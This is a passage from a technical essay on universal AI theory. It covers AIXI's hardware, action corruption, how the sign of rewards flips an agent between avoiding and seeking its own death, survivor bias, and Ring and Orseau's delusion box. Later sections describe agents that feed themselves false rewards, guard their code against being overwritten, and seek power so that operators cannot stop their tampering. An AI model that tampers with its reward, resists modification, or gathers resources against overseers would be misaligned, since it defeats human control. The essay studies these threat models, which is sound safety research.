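An agent's hardware can also matter because somebody else observes it. The trading partner in *Failures of an embodied AIXI* reads the robot's memory, and Soares adds a less contrived game in which the partner only measures the robot's temperature. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. If the robot exploits its partner, the robot gets 3 and the partner gets 0. If the partner defects, both get 1. Working out how to exploit the partner takes a lot of computation, which heats up the robot, so a wary partner defects whenever the robot gets warm.

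The robot should stay cool and collect a reward of 2. AIXItl gets only 1 because it runs through a vast number of programs before every action and has no action that would reduce this computation. Soares attributes the failure to an output, whether code or heat, that affects the world but that AIXItl does not control.

Wyeth thinks such cases are rare and compares them to negotiating with a doctor who will treat you only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. People couldn't produce most patterns either, since they can't control individual neurons. He suggests giving AIXI some control over its computations by treating them as additional actions. Neither game involves self-destruction, so an agent could fail at both and still protect its hardware.

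### What if AIXI's body disobeys it?

A person with electrodes in their brain can notice the effect on their behaviour and conclude that thinking is physical. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about whether harmless experiments on AIXI's computer could similarly teach it that an anvil is dangerous. They eventually found that they had been using different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

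AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward. This definition specifies what AIXI does in every history that it can produce itself, but not what it should do if an electrode has made its arm move in a way it never chose.

The usual extension is to take the recorded history as it stands, update the weights of the hypotheses, and act as well as possible from there. Wyeth compares this to AIXI watching the screen and the buttons while a clumsy friend plays a video game, then taking over the controller. AIXI learns how the game responds to the friend's bad moves, but not why the friend made them. It treats movements forced on it by an electrode the same way, so it never learns that something in the world can interfere with its choices.

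Wyeth's alternative ignores the recorded actions. At every step, the agent looks at its percepts and recalculates what AIXI would have chosen from the beginning:

$$a^*_t = \text{AIXI}\left(a^*_1 e_1\, a^*_2 e_2 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}\right)$$

It then acts as if the starred actions were the ones in its history. If the arm did something else, the recalculating agent attributes the difference to the environment. The method needs a fixed tie-breaking rule so that AIXI's choice is always definite. Recalculating makes the agent slower but no less computable than AIXI, because a program can still approach its choices in the limit.

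To see the difference, suppose a robot can pull a left lever, which always gives a reward of 1, or a right lever, which always gives 0.8. Engineers attach an electrode that blocks the robot's choice of the left lever three times in ten. When this happens, the arm stays still and the reward is 0.

| Agent | What its history contains after ten attempts at the left lever, on average | What it expects from choosing the left lever | Choice after enough attempts | Average reward per step |
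|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual extension | Seven pulls that paid 1, three steps of staying still that paid 0 | 1 | Left | 0.7 |
| Recalculating agent | Ten pulls, of which seven paid 1 and three paid 0 | 0.7 | Right | 0.8 |

The first agent correctly learns that pulling the lever always pays, but it wrongly records its failures to pull it as decisions to stay still. It makes this mistake because actions are a free input that AIXI never has to explain, which is the same feature that Wyeth uses against Christiano. The recalculating agent also takes its actions as a free input, but its history contains the actions it chose, so the electrode's interference shows up in the percepts it has to predict.

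### The theorem

Wyeth's theorem makes this precise for any form of interference. Let $f(a' \mid a, \text{history})$ be the probability that the body carries out action $a'$ when the agent has chosen $a$. In the example, when the agent chooses the left lever, the body pulls it with probability 0.7 and stays still with probability 0.3. Wyeth calls this action corruption.

For any environment $\mu$, one can build a second environment, $\mu_f$, that contains the interference:

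$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \mid a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a_i,\ \text{history before } i)$$

The sum runs over every action the body might have taken, weighting each by the probability that the interference produced it, and $\mu$ then responds to the body's action. In the example, $\mu$ has a left lever that always gives a reward of 1. In $\mu_f$, nobody interferes with the agent, but the left lever is faulty and gives a reward of 1 only seven times in ten.

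The theorem states that the recalculating agent, with the interference, earns in $\mu$ exactly what AIXI earns in $\mu_f$ without it:

$$V^{\,f \circ \pi_{\text{rec}}}_{\mu} = V^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ is the recalculating agent's policy, and $f \circ \pi_{\text{rec}}$ is that policy after the interference. The proof is mostly routine. Given the same percepts, both agents choose the same action, because the recalculating agent works out what AIXI would have done. On the left, $f$ changes the action on its way to the world, while on the right the same change happens inside the world. The percepts and the rewards they contain therefore have the same probabilities in both cases.

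If a program can compute the interference and $\mu$ is in AIXI's class, then $\mu_f is in the class too. The recalculating agent can therefore learn about an electrode in the same way that AIXI can learn about a faulty lever. The recalculating agent still stands outside its world, and none of its hypotheses contains the rule that chooses its actions. Wyeth changed only how the agent records its past. If this change is enough to make the agent avoid the anvil, the boundary assumption is not sufficient for self-destruction.

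### From the electrode to the anvil

The theorem guarantees only that the agent does as well as AIXI would in $\mu_f$. AIXI may do badly there, so the theorem does not by itself show that the agent avoids the anvil. For example, if $\mu_f$ contains a fatal button that AIXI has had no warning of, AIXI may press it, and the recalculating agent would then make the same mistake.

Wyeth therefore adds an informal argument with three conditions. A very good approximation of AIXI must run on a physical computer, and before engineers give the agent powerful tools, they must tamper with that computer harmlessly and let the agent learn about the outside world. The agent would then find that the interference follows the laws of physics. Magnets, heat and electrodes would each disturb its actions in ways it could predict from their effects on other machines. Once it knows those laws, a hypothesis that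 ties its failures to the state of one computer needs few additional bits. The same hypothesis predicts that an anvil could permanently block its actions and perhaps end its rewards forever.

An agent that sees its computer produce its actions might go further and conclude, as in Christiano's argument, that its choices do nothing. Wyeth doubts this, because the agent knows its own choices with certainty, while predicting them from the physics of its computer would be very difficult. The hypothesis that its choices control its body should therefore predict better, except when someone interferes, as during brain surgery.

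Wyeth does not claim the same for AIXI with the usual extension, which he thinks may eventually destroy itself. A real machine would only approximate AIXI's choices. As it got more computing power, it might attribute its earlier, poorer choices to interference. Wyeth suggests that it could then conclude that more computing power reduces interference and try to get more, but he could not prove this because the approximations may not converge smoothly. A reader suggested that such an agent would find damage to its computer easier to predict than a large improvement, and Wyeth agreed that whether it could deliberately seek more computing power remains an open question.

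## Can AIXI represent its own death?

None of AIXI's hypotheses describes an event that alters its decision rule, but many describe worlds that stop sending percepts. AIXI therefore has something close to an estimate of the probability of its own death, even if it knows nothing about its hardware.

AIXI's class of environments has to include programs that eventually stop producing percepts, because no algorithm can identify which programs will stop. A computer that approximates AIXI's mixture of environments can add a program's weight to a percept's probability only once the program has produced that percept. The weight of a program that has stopped is therefore never assigned to any later percept.

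One can still define a mixture that leaves out the silent programs, but it is harder to compute. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares the two versions of Solomonoff's prior. The predictions of the usual version are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to them. For some universal computers, the predictions of the version without the silent programs are not limit-computable.

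### Missing probability as death

As a formula, the semimeasure loss of an environment $\nu$ at step $t$ is

$$L_\nu(\text{history}, a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid \text{history}, a_t)$$

AIXI's own estimate, $L_\xi$, is the average of its hypotheses' losses, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each hypothesis. If it gives 90 per cent of the weight to hypotheses in which the world is certain to continue, so that the loss is zero, and 10 per cent to hypotheses with a loss of one half, its estimate is 5 per cent.

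Martin and colleagues define death as the absence of a percept because the agent chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept. If the next percept never comes, the agent never acts again.

They also prove that this definition agrees with a more familiar one, in which death is a state with a reward of 0. For any environment with missing probability, they construct a second environment with an extra "death percept". Its probability at each step equals the probability missing at that step in the original. Once it arrives, it repeats forever with a reward of 0, whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the added histories add no reward after death. An agent that maximises value therefore behaves as though death were a state with a reward of 0, even if death is not written into its program.

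The result depends on how one defines value. Hutter's older formula for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in histories that never end. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends. The second gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, after which the world continues forever without further rewards. An agent using the older formula chooses the second action, because the formula ignores the reward of 1. Martin and colleagues' formula counts every reward received before the end, so their agent chooses the first.

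*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the idea to the agent's actions. If the probabilities a policy assigns to its possible actions sum to less than one, the shortfall can represent the chance that the agent fails to act and ceases to exist.

### Moving the zero of the reward scale

Martin and colleagues next consider AIμ, the agent that already knows its environment. An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of 0. They prove that AIμ therefore avoids any such action if all rewards are non-negative and some available action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes such an action whenever it can, because 0 is higher than any negative total.

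*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of uncertain death, a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the environment has a 1/2 probability of ending before the agent receives the reward. A reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so the weights add up to 1.

An agent that always chooses action 1 gets

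$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 1 = 1$$

An agent that always chooses action 2 receives the reward at step $t$ only if it has survived $t$ risks, which has probability $2^{-t}$. Its value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \frac{2}{3}$$

AIμ therefore chooses action 1. If its designers subtract 3 from both rewards, action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 gives −1. The values of the actions become −2 and −1/3, so AIμ chooses action 2, which will probably kill it within two steps.

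The preference reverses well before the rewards become negative:

| Subtracted from every reward | Value of always choosing action 1 | Value of always choosing action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Either |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | Action 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −1/3 | Action 2 |

Adding a positive constant to every reward makes survival more valuable, and subtracting one makes it less valuable. The subtraction applies at every step if the agent chooses action 1, for a total weight of 1, but only while the agent lives if it chooses action 2, for an expected total weight of 1/3. In a world that never ends, the subtraction would lower every policy's value by the same amount, so the ranking would not change. Leike and Hutter note that one can shift the rewards without affecting the best policy if the environment's probabilities sum to one. Multiplying all rewards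 by a positive number does not change the ranking, whether or not the world can end.

Designers can avoid the reversal by including death as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others. In the perilous environment, the reward for death would be −3 per step after the shift. Action 2 would have a value of −7/3, so AIμ would still prefer action 1 by the same margin of 1/3.

Martin and colleagues suggest using the reversal to control AI. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Its designers would not have to specify what level of competence is dangerous, a specification that a clever agent might find a way around. But Martin and colleagues add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant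 design challenge.

### Does the reversal need an incomputable agent?

The perilous environment involves only a coin flip, and its best policy can be calculated by hand. The reversal therefore does not require incomputability. It is enough that a finished history earns no further reward and that the agent can influence when its history ends.

Ordinary reinforcement learning often meets both conditions. Many tasks consist of episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze, and researchers usually set the value of everything after an episode ends to 0. A reward of −1 per step then makes a robot hurry to the maze's exit. Adding 2 to every reward makes it stay inside as long as it can. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in tasks that end.

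*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports the effect in adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A second program, the discriminator, estimates how likely each action is to have come from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when that estimate is higher. One common formula turns these estimates into rewards that are never negative, which encourages agents to prolong their episodes. Another produces only negative rewards, which encourages agents to end them early.

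In their example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. With the positive formula, the agent gets a reward of about 0.3 for moving from state 1 to state 2, about 0.48 for reaching the goal, and almost nothing for moving back from state 2 to state 1. If each step of delay cuts a reward by 1 per cent, the expert's route is worth about 0.77. Going back to state 1 once before finishing is worth about 1.06, because the agent collects the 0.3 twice. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected this bias by also learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode.

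The bias can also make a poor method look good. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that rewards with a suitable sign can produce good results even without expert demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such methods, therefore includes a pair of small worlds that differ only in the sign of their rewards. The reward is +1 per step in one world, so the agent should keep going, and −1 per step in the other, so it should stop early. A method biased toward long or short episodes does well in one world and badly in the other.

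*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) questions whether zero is a neutral value. Zero underestimates the state in which the episode ended if all rewards are positive, and overestimates it if all are negative. The paper proposes deliberately giving that state a low value whatever the rewards. This suits tasks in which an early end means failure, but it would discourage an agent from finishing a task that ends in success.

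In these systems, the designer decides where an episode ends, such as at the exit of a maze, and can change the value of that ending. AIXI's hypothesis class, however, always includes worlds that end, whether or not the designer wants them, and its standard value function assigns 0 to the time after they end. With the usual rewards from 0 to 1, this makes death the worst possible outcome. With rewards from −1 to 0, which a designer might choose because the range looks equivalent, death is the best possible outcome.

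### What does an agent learn from surviving?

AIXI, unlike AIμ, has to estimate the danger from experience. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with its normalised counterpart, which keeps the relative probabilities of the percepts but raises them until they sum to one. The two worlds look alike to an agent that is still alive, except that nothing in the normalised world can kill it. If $L_i$ is the risk at step $i$ in the risky world, Bayes' rule gives

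$$\frac{\text{weight of risky world after } t \text{ steps}}{\text{weight of safe world after } t \text{ steps}} = \frac{\text{prior weight of risky world}}{\text{prior weight of safe world}}\times\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-L_i)$$

The ratio never rises, and it falls each time the agent survives a step that carried a risk. Suppose an agent initially considers two worlds equally probable, one with a 10 per cent risk of death at every step and one with no risk. After 20 steps the ratio is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, and the agent gives the risky world a probability of about 11 per cent. It then estimates the risk of the next step at about 1.1 per cent, although the risk is still 10 per cent if it is in the risky world.

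Martin and colleagues also prove a stronger result for AIXI with its universal prior. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying at the next step goes to zero along its actual history, however dangerous the environment is. This result holds in the limit, and few agents would survive long enough to get close to it. With a constant 10 per cent risk of death at each step, fewer than three agents in 100,000 survive 100 steps.

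Martin and colleagues find these results counterintuitive and attribute them to an observation selection effect, since AIXI only experiences histories in which it is alive. Only its own death would be evidence for the risky world over its safe counterpart, and AIXI can't learn from its own death.

### Is the survivor making a mistake?

Writers on natural catastrophes have debated the same inference. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that people underestimate the risk of such events because they can only observe histories in which humans survived. In its simple model, if a catastrophe has a probability of 1/2 and humans have a 1/10 chance of surviving it, only about 9 per cent of the histories that contain people also contain the catastrophe. Someone who took the historical record at face value would conclude that the event was much rarer than it is.

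Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning overlooks that long survival is itself evidence of a low catastrophe rate. Given that life has survived for a long time, the record does tend to contain fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But Thomas shows that in a simple model these two effects cancel, so a long record remains a reliable guide to the risk. He compares the survivor to someone who estimates a coin's bias from many tosses.

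A misleading analogy makes the selection effect seem more important than it is. Someone who catches only large fish with a wide-meshed net learns little about the small fish in the pond. But Thomas points out that if the net's maker designed it to catch every fish there, the wide mesh is evidence that the pond has no small ones. The fisher could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that limitation alone does not make the evidence worthless.

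Pruss (2024) describes a castaway who has only mushrooms to eat. Half of the species kill instantly 99 per cent of the time, the other half do so 1 per cent of the time, and the castaway doesn't know which are which. By Bayes' rule, one safe meal raises the probability that the species is one of the safer ones from 50 to 99 per cent. The risk of eating it again is therefore about 2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an untried species. Someone who ignored the evidence of survival would have no reason to stay with the species they had already eaten. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) similarly argues that a prisoner who lives through an execution can learn something from having survived, despite the selection effect.

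A count of survivors supports the same view of the 20-step example. If engineers start 100 agents in the risky world and 100 in the safe one, about 12 in the risky world and all 100 in the safe one are still running after 20 steps. About 11 per cent of the survivors are therefore in the risky world, which is the probability that each survivor assigns to being there. The 12 are too confident that they are in the safe world, but they have made the best use of their evidence, so any fault in their reasoning would have to lie in the prior.

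A commenter in the online discussion *Learning Russian Roulette* shows how the prior matters by comparing two hypotheses. Under the first, everyone who plays has a 1/6 chance of dying each round. Under the second, the player is exempt and always survives, but everyone else has that chance. Each survival multiplies the odds in favour of the exemption by 6/5, so a player who survives often enough will come to believe in it. If describing the exemption takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis starts out about a million times less probable, and the player must survive about 76 rounds to consider the two equally likely. If no one is exempt, about one player in a million survives that many rounds.

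To grow more confident in its own safety, an agent only has to reason by Bayes' rule and include a safe version of the world among its hypotheses. It doesn't need an incomputable prior or a boundary between itself and the world, since an ordinary calculator can reproduce all of these updates.

### Why AIXI may still fear the cliff

AIXI's confidence that it will survive applies only to the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues imagine a world in which one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff to certain death. As long as AIXI keeps choosing the safe action, a world with a deadly cliff and a world with a harmless one produce the same percepts, so their relative weights never change. After a million safe steps, AIXI is nearly certain that it will survive another, but it may still expect to die if it jumps.

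AIXI can find out whether its fear of jumping is justified only by jumping, and the same applies to dropping an anvil for the first time. Safe experience with other actions helps only if some of AIXI's hypotheses connect those actions to dropping the anvil, for example by making all actions equally risky. Otherwise, its caution depends on the weights it initially gave its hypotheses.

### Missing probability as ignorance

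In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong arguments that semimeasure loss and death tend to coincide. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of the paper, Wyeth repeats that nobody has sufficiently justified interpreting the loss as death. A program that stops producing output may only have stopped making predictions, as a weather model does when it reaches the last day of its forecast.

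On this reading, the missing probability belongs to percepts that will arrive but that the hypothesis can't predict. Suppose a hypothesis gives percept 0 a probability of 1/2 and percept 1 a probability of 1/4. The missing quarter could go to either percept or be divided between them, so the true probability of percept 0 could be anything from 1/2 to 3/4. The set of all probability distributions that fit a semimeasure in this way is its credal set, or core.

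An agent then needs a rule for choosing actions when it has many distributions instead of one. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, a kind of average that also works when probabilities don't add up. For the semimeasures at issue here, it equals the lowest expected value in the credal set:

$$\text{Choquet value of } \pi = \min_{p\,\in\,\text{core}}\ \mathbb{E}_p\left[\gamma_1 r_1+\gamma_2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

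where each $p$ is one way of completing the probabilities that result when policy $\pi$ acts in the environment. In effect, the agent assumes that whenever its predictions give out, the worst possible rewards follow.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. This is the same as the death state of Martin and colleagues, so both readings give the same values and AIXI behaves identically under each. The readings differ when 0 is not the lowest reward. The perilous environment shows this difference and the effect of normalisation, which removes the loss by sharing it among the percepts that the hypothesis predicts. Each cell of the table gives the value of always choosing action 1, then the value of always choosing action 2.

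| Treatment of the missing probability | Original rewards | After subtracting 3 | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with a fixed value of 0 | 1 and 2/3 | −2 and −1/3 | 1, then 2 after the shift |
| Ignorance, if only the two listed rewards are possible | 1 and 4/3 | −2 and −5/3 | 2 in both cases |
| Ignorance, if a reward of 0 is also possible before the shift | 1 and 2/3 | −2 and −7/3 | 1 in both cases |
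| Normalisation | 1 and 2 | −2 and −1 | 2 in both cases |

The Choquet value removes the reversal because when the reward scale shifts, the worst possible reward shifts with it. But the agent's caution now depends on which rewards its designers list as possible, including any that the environment never gives. If the lowest reward on the list is 1, the agent assumes that it will receive at least 1 per step after its predictions run out, and takes the risk. This is reasonable if the percepts will continue, but if the environment ends, the agent has taken the risk for rewards it will never receive.

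Ignorance alone doesn't justify expecting the worst either, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. They suggest looking for a well-founded normalisation instead, but see no canonical one. Normalisation would also remove the agent's only sign of danger under a silent hypothesis. In the perilous environment, the normalised agent sees no danger in action 2 and expects to receive 2 at every step.

The two readings also differ in how hard their values are to compute. If all rewards are non-negative and 0 is possible, a program can approach the standard value from below. Wyeth and Hutter note that the value under the death reading generally can't be approached this way if rewards can be negative.

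Neither reading connects the missing probability to AIXI's hardware. One program that models a crushed robot might stop producing percepts, while another might output black images and the lowest possible reward forever. With rewards from 0 to 1, AIXI values both futures at 0. With rewards from −1 to 0, the standard value function makes the future without percepts the best possible and the one with black images the worst, although both programs describe the same accident.

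AIXI's incomputable prior lets it represent the end of its percepts, even though it stands outside its world and does not represent the machine that produces its actions. A computable agent can do the same if its designers add a final state. In AIXI, the endings come from programs that stop producing percepts, and nobody can tell in advance which programs will do so. If these endings are interpreted as death, whether AIXI avoids or seeks them depends on where its designers set the zero of the reward scale.

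## Why would an agent feed itself false rewards?

An agent that predicts its own death correctly can still fail its designers if it can reach the channel that carries its rewards. AI researchers call this wireheading, after 1950s laboratory rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. According to the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not train it by giving it rewards. Ring and Orseau formally modelled a similar worry and asked which goals would lead an agent to deceive itself.

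### How the delusion box works

The model splits the environment in two. The agent's task takes place in an inner environment, and the delusion box lies between the inner environment and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts:

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\ a^e_t \rangle$$

The inner environment receives the ordinary action $a^e_t$ and responds with an observation $o^e_t$. The other part, $d_t$, is a program that the box runs on this observation, so the agent receives

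$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Suppose the inner environment sends a picture of a half-built wall and a reward of 0.2. If the agent has programmed the box to replace every reward with 1, the agent sees the same picture but receives a reward of 1.

The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. Ring and Orseau compare it to a simpler accident, in which designers reward a robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and the robot learns to turn in circles.

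The box and the inner environment together form one ordinary environment, and AIXI's hypothesis class contains programs that describe it correctly. A learning agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to become as confident of this as their arguments require.

### Four agents with different goals

All four agents choose actions as AIXI does, by maximising expected utility under a prior $\rho$. They differ in the utility they assign to a history $h$ and in which future steps they count.

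| Agent | Utility at a given step | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest percept | Every step up to $m$ steps ahead, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once, and otherwise 0 | Every future step, each with half the weight of the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Every step up to $m$ steps ahead, equally |
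| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the prior weight of all environments that fit the history | Only the step that is $m$ steps ahead |

AIXI is the reward-seeking agent with the universal prior. Let $P(DB)$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it programs the box to output 1, it gets 1 per step when the box exists and at worst 0 when it doesn't, so its average reward is at least $P(DB)$. If it works honestly, it gets $\bar r$ when the box exists and at best 1 when it doesn't. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

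$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + \bigl(1-P(DB)\bigr)$$

which rearranges to

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For an expected honest reward of 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. It rises to about 0.91 for an expected honest reward of 0.9 and reaches 1 only if the expected honest reward is already the maximum.

The agent may well use the box sooner, because the calculation assumes the best case for honest work and the worst case for the box. Suppose instead that the agent has 100 steps left, that honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step whether or not the box exists, and that trying the box for one step shows whether it works. Honest work then yields 60 in total. Trying the box yields 100 if it works and 59.4 if it doesn't, so trying it has the higher expected reward if the agent thinks the probability that it works is above about 1.5 per cent.

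The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal, but its goal depends only on what it observes. Suppose it wants to see a finished tower, that three suitable observations would satisfy the goal, and that building the tower takes ten steps. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so using the delusion box is worth at least $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-3}$, where $P(DB)$ is the probability the agent assigns to the box, and building the tower is worth at most $2^{-10}$. The agent will therefore fake the tower once $P(DB)$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1 per cent.

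One example shows how the prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker differ. Suppose each is certain that the box exists and knows that the inner environment will send four binary digits, with all 16 possible sequences equally likely. Without the box, the prediction-seeker expects to guess two digits correctly. If it programs the box to output only zeros, it gets all four right. Ring and Orseau argue more generally that a predictor needs fewer mistakes to become convinced that a box exists than to learn everything about the inner environment, so it switches to the box before it has learned to predict the real world.

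The knowledge-seeker wants to rule out as many environments as possible. If the box outputs zeros, all 16 sequences remain possible, so $\rho(h)$ stays at 1 and the utility at −1. If the agent leaves the box alone, each digit rules out half the remaining sequences, and after four digits the utility is −1/16. The agent can't learn anything about the inner environment from a program it wrote itself, so it has no reason to keep using the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

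*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) makes this escape depend on the box being unable to produce random observations. A box that sent the result of a fair coin toss at every step would halve $\rho(h)$ each time, although the agent would learn nothing about the inner environment. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) distinguishes this entropy-seeking agent from an information-seeking one, which maximises the expected change in its beliefs about which environment it is in. Tossing a coin that it already knows to be fair doesn't change those beliefs. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that the information-seeking agent does not count noise as information.

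### Which assumption is responsible?

Ring and Orseau's arguments are not full proofs, but the one about the reward-seeker is fairly secure because it only compares two expected values. Its weak point is the assumption that the agent has become confident enough that the box exists. AIXI may stop exploring before it finds the box, so the argument applies only if AIXI becomes convinced.

AIμ closes this gap because it assigns probability 1 to a box that exists, which is above the threshold for every honest reward below 1. The delusion therefore doesn't require the universal prior. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* adds that the arguments still hold if the agent replaces its mixture of environments with the single program that best explains its history.

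The agent doesn't need to breach the agent-world boundary to feed itself false rewards either, because it alters only its percepts, and AIXI's theory has always allowed actions to influence percepts. A reward-seeker using the delusion box understands what the box does, whereas an AIXI that drops an anvil on itself may misunderstand what will happen.

An agent can have reason to feed itself false percepts even without a reward signal or a human supervisor. The goal-seeker's utility depends only on percepts, and a box that can output any percepts can output the ones that score highest.

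The knowledge-seeker complicates this diagnosis, because it too calculates its utility from its history of actions and percepts. But its utility depends on how well a percept, given the action before it, rules out possible environments, and a percept the agent has written itself rules out none. The prediction-seeker also takes its actions into account, yet it still deludes itself, because the percepts it writes are the easiest to predict. The delusion thus requires a utility that the agent can satisfy with percepts it has made itself, and AIXI's percept-based reward is the simplest example. Hibbard proposes calculating utility instead from a model of the world that the agent infers from both its observations and its actions.

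### What changes when the agent can die?

Ring and Orseau next make the agent mortal. Its program is now stored in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it, but runs on an infinitely fast computer outside the environment. Each action has a third part, in which the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program comes next. The agent accounts for this when it plans.

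For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. They then consider a special case in which the only possible programs are the reward-seeker and a "simpleton" that always repeats the same action and sets the box to output a reward of 0. The reward-seeker's box changes only the reward, so the agent still sees everything else, including what its true reward would have been.

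The reward-seeker does best by making the box output 1 at every step. It then receives a reward of 1 if its program is intact and 0 if the simpleton has replaced it, which is the survival agent's utility. Since both agents also count the same future steps, they have the same best policy. Ring and Orseau state this result for agents that know their environment (Statement 6), but they expect a learning agent to behave the same way in the limit.

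A small example shows that the result depends on both the box and mortality. Suppose an agent has 100 steps and can either work or guard its computer at each one. It can also program the box while doing either, because the box uses a separate part of the action. Honest work gives a reward of 0.6 and guarding gives none. If the agent's code is at risk, each step of work carries a 1 per cent chance that something overwrites it before the reward arrives, and guarding removes this risk for that step.

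| World | Total from always working | Total from always guarding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box, code safe | 60 | 0 | Work |
| Box, code safe | 100 | 100 | Either |
| No box, code at risk | 37.7 | 0 | Work |
| Box, code at risk | 62.8 | 100 | Guard |

An agent that has the box but faces no risk of death stops caring whether it works. If it faces the risk without the box, it keeps working, though it would also guard itself if doing so made its later work safer. When both are present, work no longer adds to its reward, so its actions are useful only for protecting itself.

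Hutter's reason for expecting AIXI to refuse drugs therefore applies only to drugs that shorten its life. An agent that can collect false rewards and still guard its hardware loses no future reward by doing so.

The reward-seeker can also defend itself well. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use but note that, unlike a human drug user, it can still reason and receive information about the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, which blinds them to danger. A mortal goal-seeker might first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, or it might pursue its goal honestly. A mortal prediction-seeker needs new information to stay alive, but that information causes prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker protects its code because it needs the code to investigate anything, but survival alone does not satisfy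 it.

A survival agent is not guaranteed to stay competent. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent chooses action 0, then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never chooses action 0 again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful.

Once AIXI controls the box, it would have the same reason to guard a machine if it expects damage to that machine to end its rewards, even though it cannot represent its own decision rule being overwritten. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that an AI system that maximises reward might expect its operators to intervene if they caught it tampering, so it would first seek enough power to tamper safely.

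### How would an agent discover that it can control its reward?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue for a step that Ring and Orseau assumed. They consider an idealised agent whose observations carry information about its goal, and argue that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". When people send a large reward because they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

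The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows this number to the agent, which takes it as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits two hypotheses, that its reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera sees.

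Suppose a box displays an agent's reward as a number, and a camera reads that number. The agent can test whether its reward depends on what the box displays or on what the camera sees by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Because the reward arrives through the camera, the agent receives the number on the paper, whatever the box displays. From then on, it tries to make the camera see a 1, the highest reward, forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people might all damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce that risk, so the agent ends up competing with people for all usable energy.

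The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical reward signal.
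4. An experiment that separates this hypothesis from the intended one is cheap, whichever of the two is true.
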